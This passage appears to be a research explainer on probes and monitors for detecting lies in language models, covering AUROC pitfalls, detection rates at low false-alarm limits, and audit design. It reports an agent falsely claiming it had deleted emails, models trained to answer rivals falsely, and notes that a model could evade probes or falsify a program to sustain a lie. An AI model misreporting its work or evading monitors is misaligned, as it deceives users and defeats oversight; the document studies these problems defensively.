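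*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can rank cases backwards. In the study's game, the prompt tells the model whether a secret value is 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. With allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't tell them apart. With rivals, they are always opposites, so if the probe has learned the expected answer, it will get almost every ranking the wrong way round.

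A version of Gemma 2 9B had learned to answer every rival falsely. When tested on conversations with rivals, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value, while a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000. The second probe could still recover the true value, so the 0.006 alone doesn't show that the model had erased or hidden it. The perfect score doesn't show that the model believed the value, because the prompt stated it and the probe may have found a stored copy.

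### High AUROC, few detections

Because lies are probably rare among a model's answers, a deception monitor needs a very low false-alarm rate, and a high AUROC is little evidence that it performs well at that rate. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments, then added a pressure such as an order from an authority or a corrupted file. An automatic judge compared what each model told the user with the record of what it had seen and done. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query allowance before deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted everything the user wanted gone.

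The judge found misleading reports in 24.8% of the runs it could decide for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5. Zhang and colleagues also replayed transcripts from Gemini models through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's hidden states. For explicit false claims, these were the results on 37 misleading runs and 295 others:

| Limit on false alarms, per turn | Misleading runs caught |
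|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but at the strictest limit on false alarms it caught only 7 of the 37 runs (18.9%). With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 34%. The limit also applies to single turns, and a run averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be higher than the limit.

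Suppose the rates did hold for whole runs and 10 runs in 10,000 were deceptive. At the 1% limit, the monitor would catch about two of them and raise 100 false alarms. At the 5% limit, it would catch all ten and raise 500 false alarms. That could still be useful if someone had time to read 510 transcripts, though only ten of them would show deception.

These labels mark misleading reports regardless of intent, so an agent that reports success too readily would get the same label as one that set out to deceive. The hidden states also came from GLM-4.7-Flash, so they can't reveal what Gemini believed. The execution record does show what information the agent had received before it reported, which a comparison of two chatbot answers can't show.

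Small changes in how the threshold is set can greatly affect detection rates. Cooney and colleagues repeated a well-known 2025 experiment in which an instruction probe had caught 96% of role-played lies at a 1% false-alarm limit. The published code had set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the probe judged each response by its average score. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from whole-response scores instead, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

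### Why a weak signal can still help an audit

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector could support a confident claim about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% chance that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They consider this well out of reach. The weak hope is that a detector can be useful as one of several tools in an audit, even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than to lying.

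An audit can succeed with a weaker signal than a check on a single answer needs, because it judges a model on many answers. Suppose a detector flags 30% of lies and 10% of honest answers. A single flag is poor evidence when lies are rare. But if an auditor asks 40 questions about a suspected behaviour, a model that lies about it will trigger about 12 flags and an honest one about 4. The auditor can then look for the behaviour itself, for example by giving the model tasks where it should appear.

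The 40 answers aren't independent, though. A detector that reacts to the subject of the questions could flag all of them even if the model is honest. Cooney and colleagues therefore included control questions of the same form about behaviours their models didn't have, such as whether a gender model had information about the user's hair colour. If the detector flags more answers to the suspect questions than to the controls, that is better evidence of deception than the number of flags alone.

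If a model's repeated answers get unusually low probe scores whenever a question concerns its own goals or training, that disagreement between consistency and the probe would justify further tests, but it would not show that the model is lying.

This argument may not apply to a model that has learned to avoid the detector. Cooney and colleagues didn't train their models to evade the probes, and a model trained to do so might leave a weaker signal or none. Low scores in an audit would then be little evidence that the model isn't being deceptive.

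### Separating doubt from disbelief

A model that disbelieves an answer should behave differently in other tasks from one that is only unsure of it. If the model disbelieves "Russia", it should treat that answer as false in those tasks, and in many cases use a particular rival answer instead. If it is only unsure, no other answer needs to have much support.

| Test | If the model is unsure of its answer | If it disbelieves its answer |
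|---|---|---|
| Compare internal scores for several candidate answers | No candidate is clearly ahead | The repeated answer scores clearly below a rival |
| Remove the reason to mislead and ask again | The answer stays the same or varies | The model switches to the same rival each time |
| Set a task that depends on the fact | The model checks, or acts on different answers in different runs | The model acts on the rival answer |

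Comparing internal scores can't show on its own whether a model is being deceptive. As described earlier, a model may rank the true answer first internally and never produce it, with no sign of a motive to hide it. The probe would also need training data in which truth doesn't coincide with likelihood, obedience or the role the model is playing. Otherwise, its ranking might reflect one of those instead.

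Removing the model's reason to mislead gives stronger evidence, provided the rest of the prompt stays the same. Cooney and colleagues warn against changing a belief while testing it. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" probably does little harm, but starting it with part of the answer could give the model the belief that the test then finds. If the model returns to its old answer when the motive is restored, the first change is less likely to have been an accidental effect of the new wording.

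A model's actions in the same conversation are the most convincing evidence, because we don't have to assume that its beliefs carry over from another context. Suppose a prompt rewards a model for flattering Russia, and the model tells the user in all fifteen samples that Russia has the most time zones. But when it has to write a scheduling program in the same conversation, the program gives France twelve zones and Russia eleven. If the model also changes its answer to "France" without the reward, it almost certainly had the correct information and was misrepresenting it. If the program's figures vary from run to run, or give Russia more zones than France, doubt or an honest mistake is the better explanation.

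A model could also falsify the program to keep up the lie. The test therefore works best when acting on the false answer would interfere with another of the model's goals, such as passing the program's own checks. Designing such a test requires some idea of those goals, but Smith and colleagues point out that researchers often know as little about a model's goals as about its beliefs.
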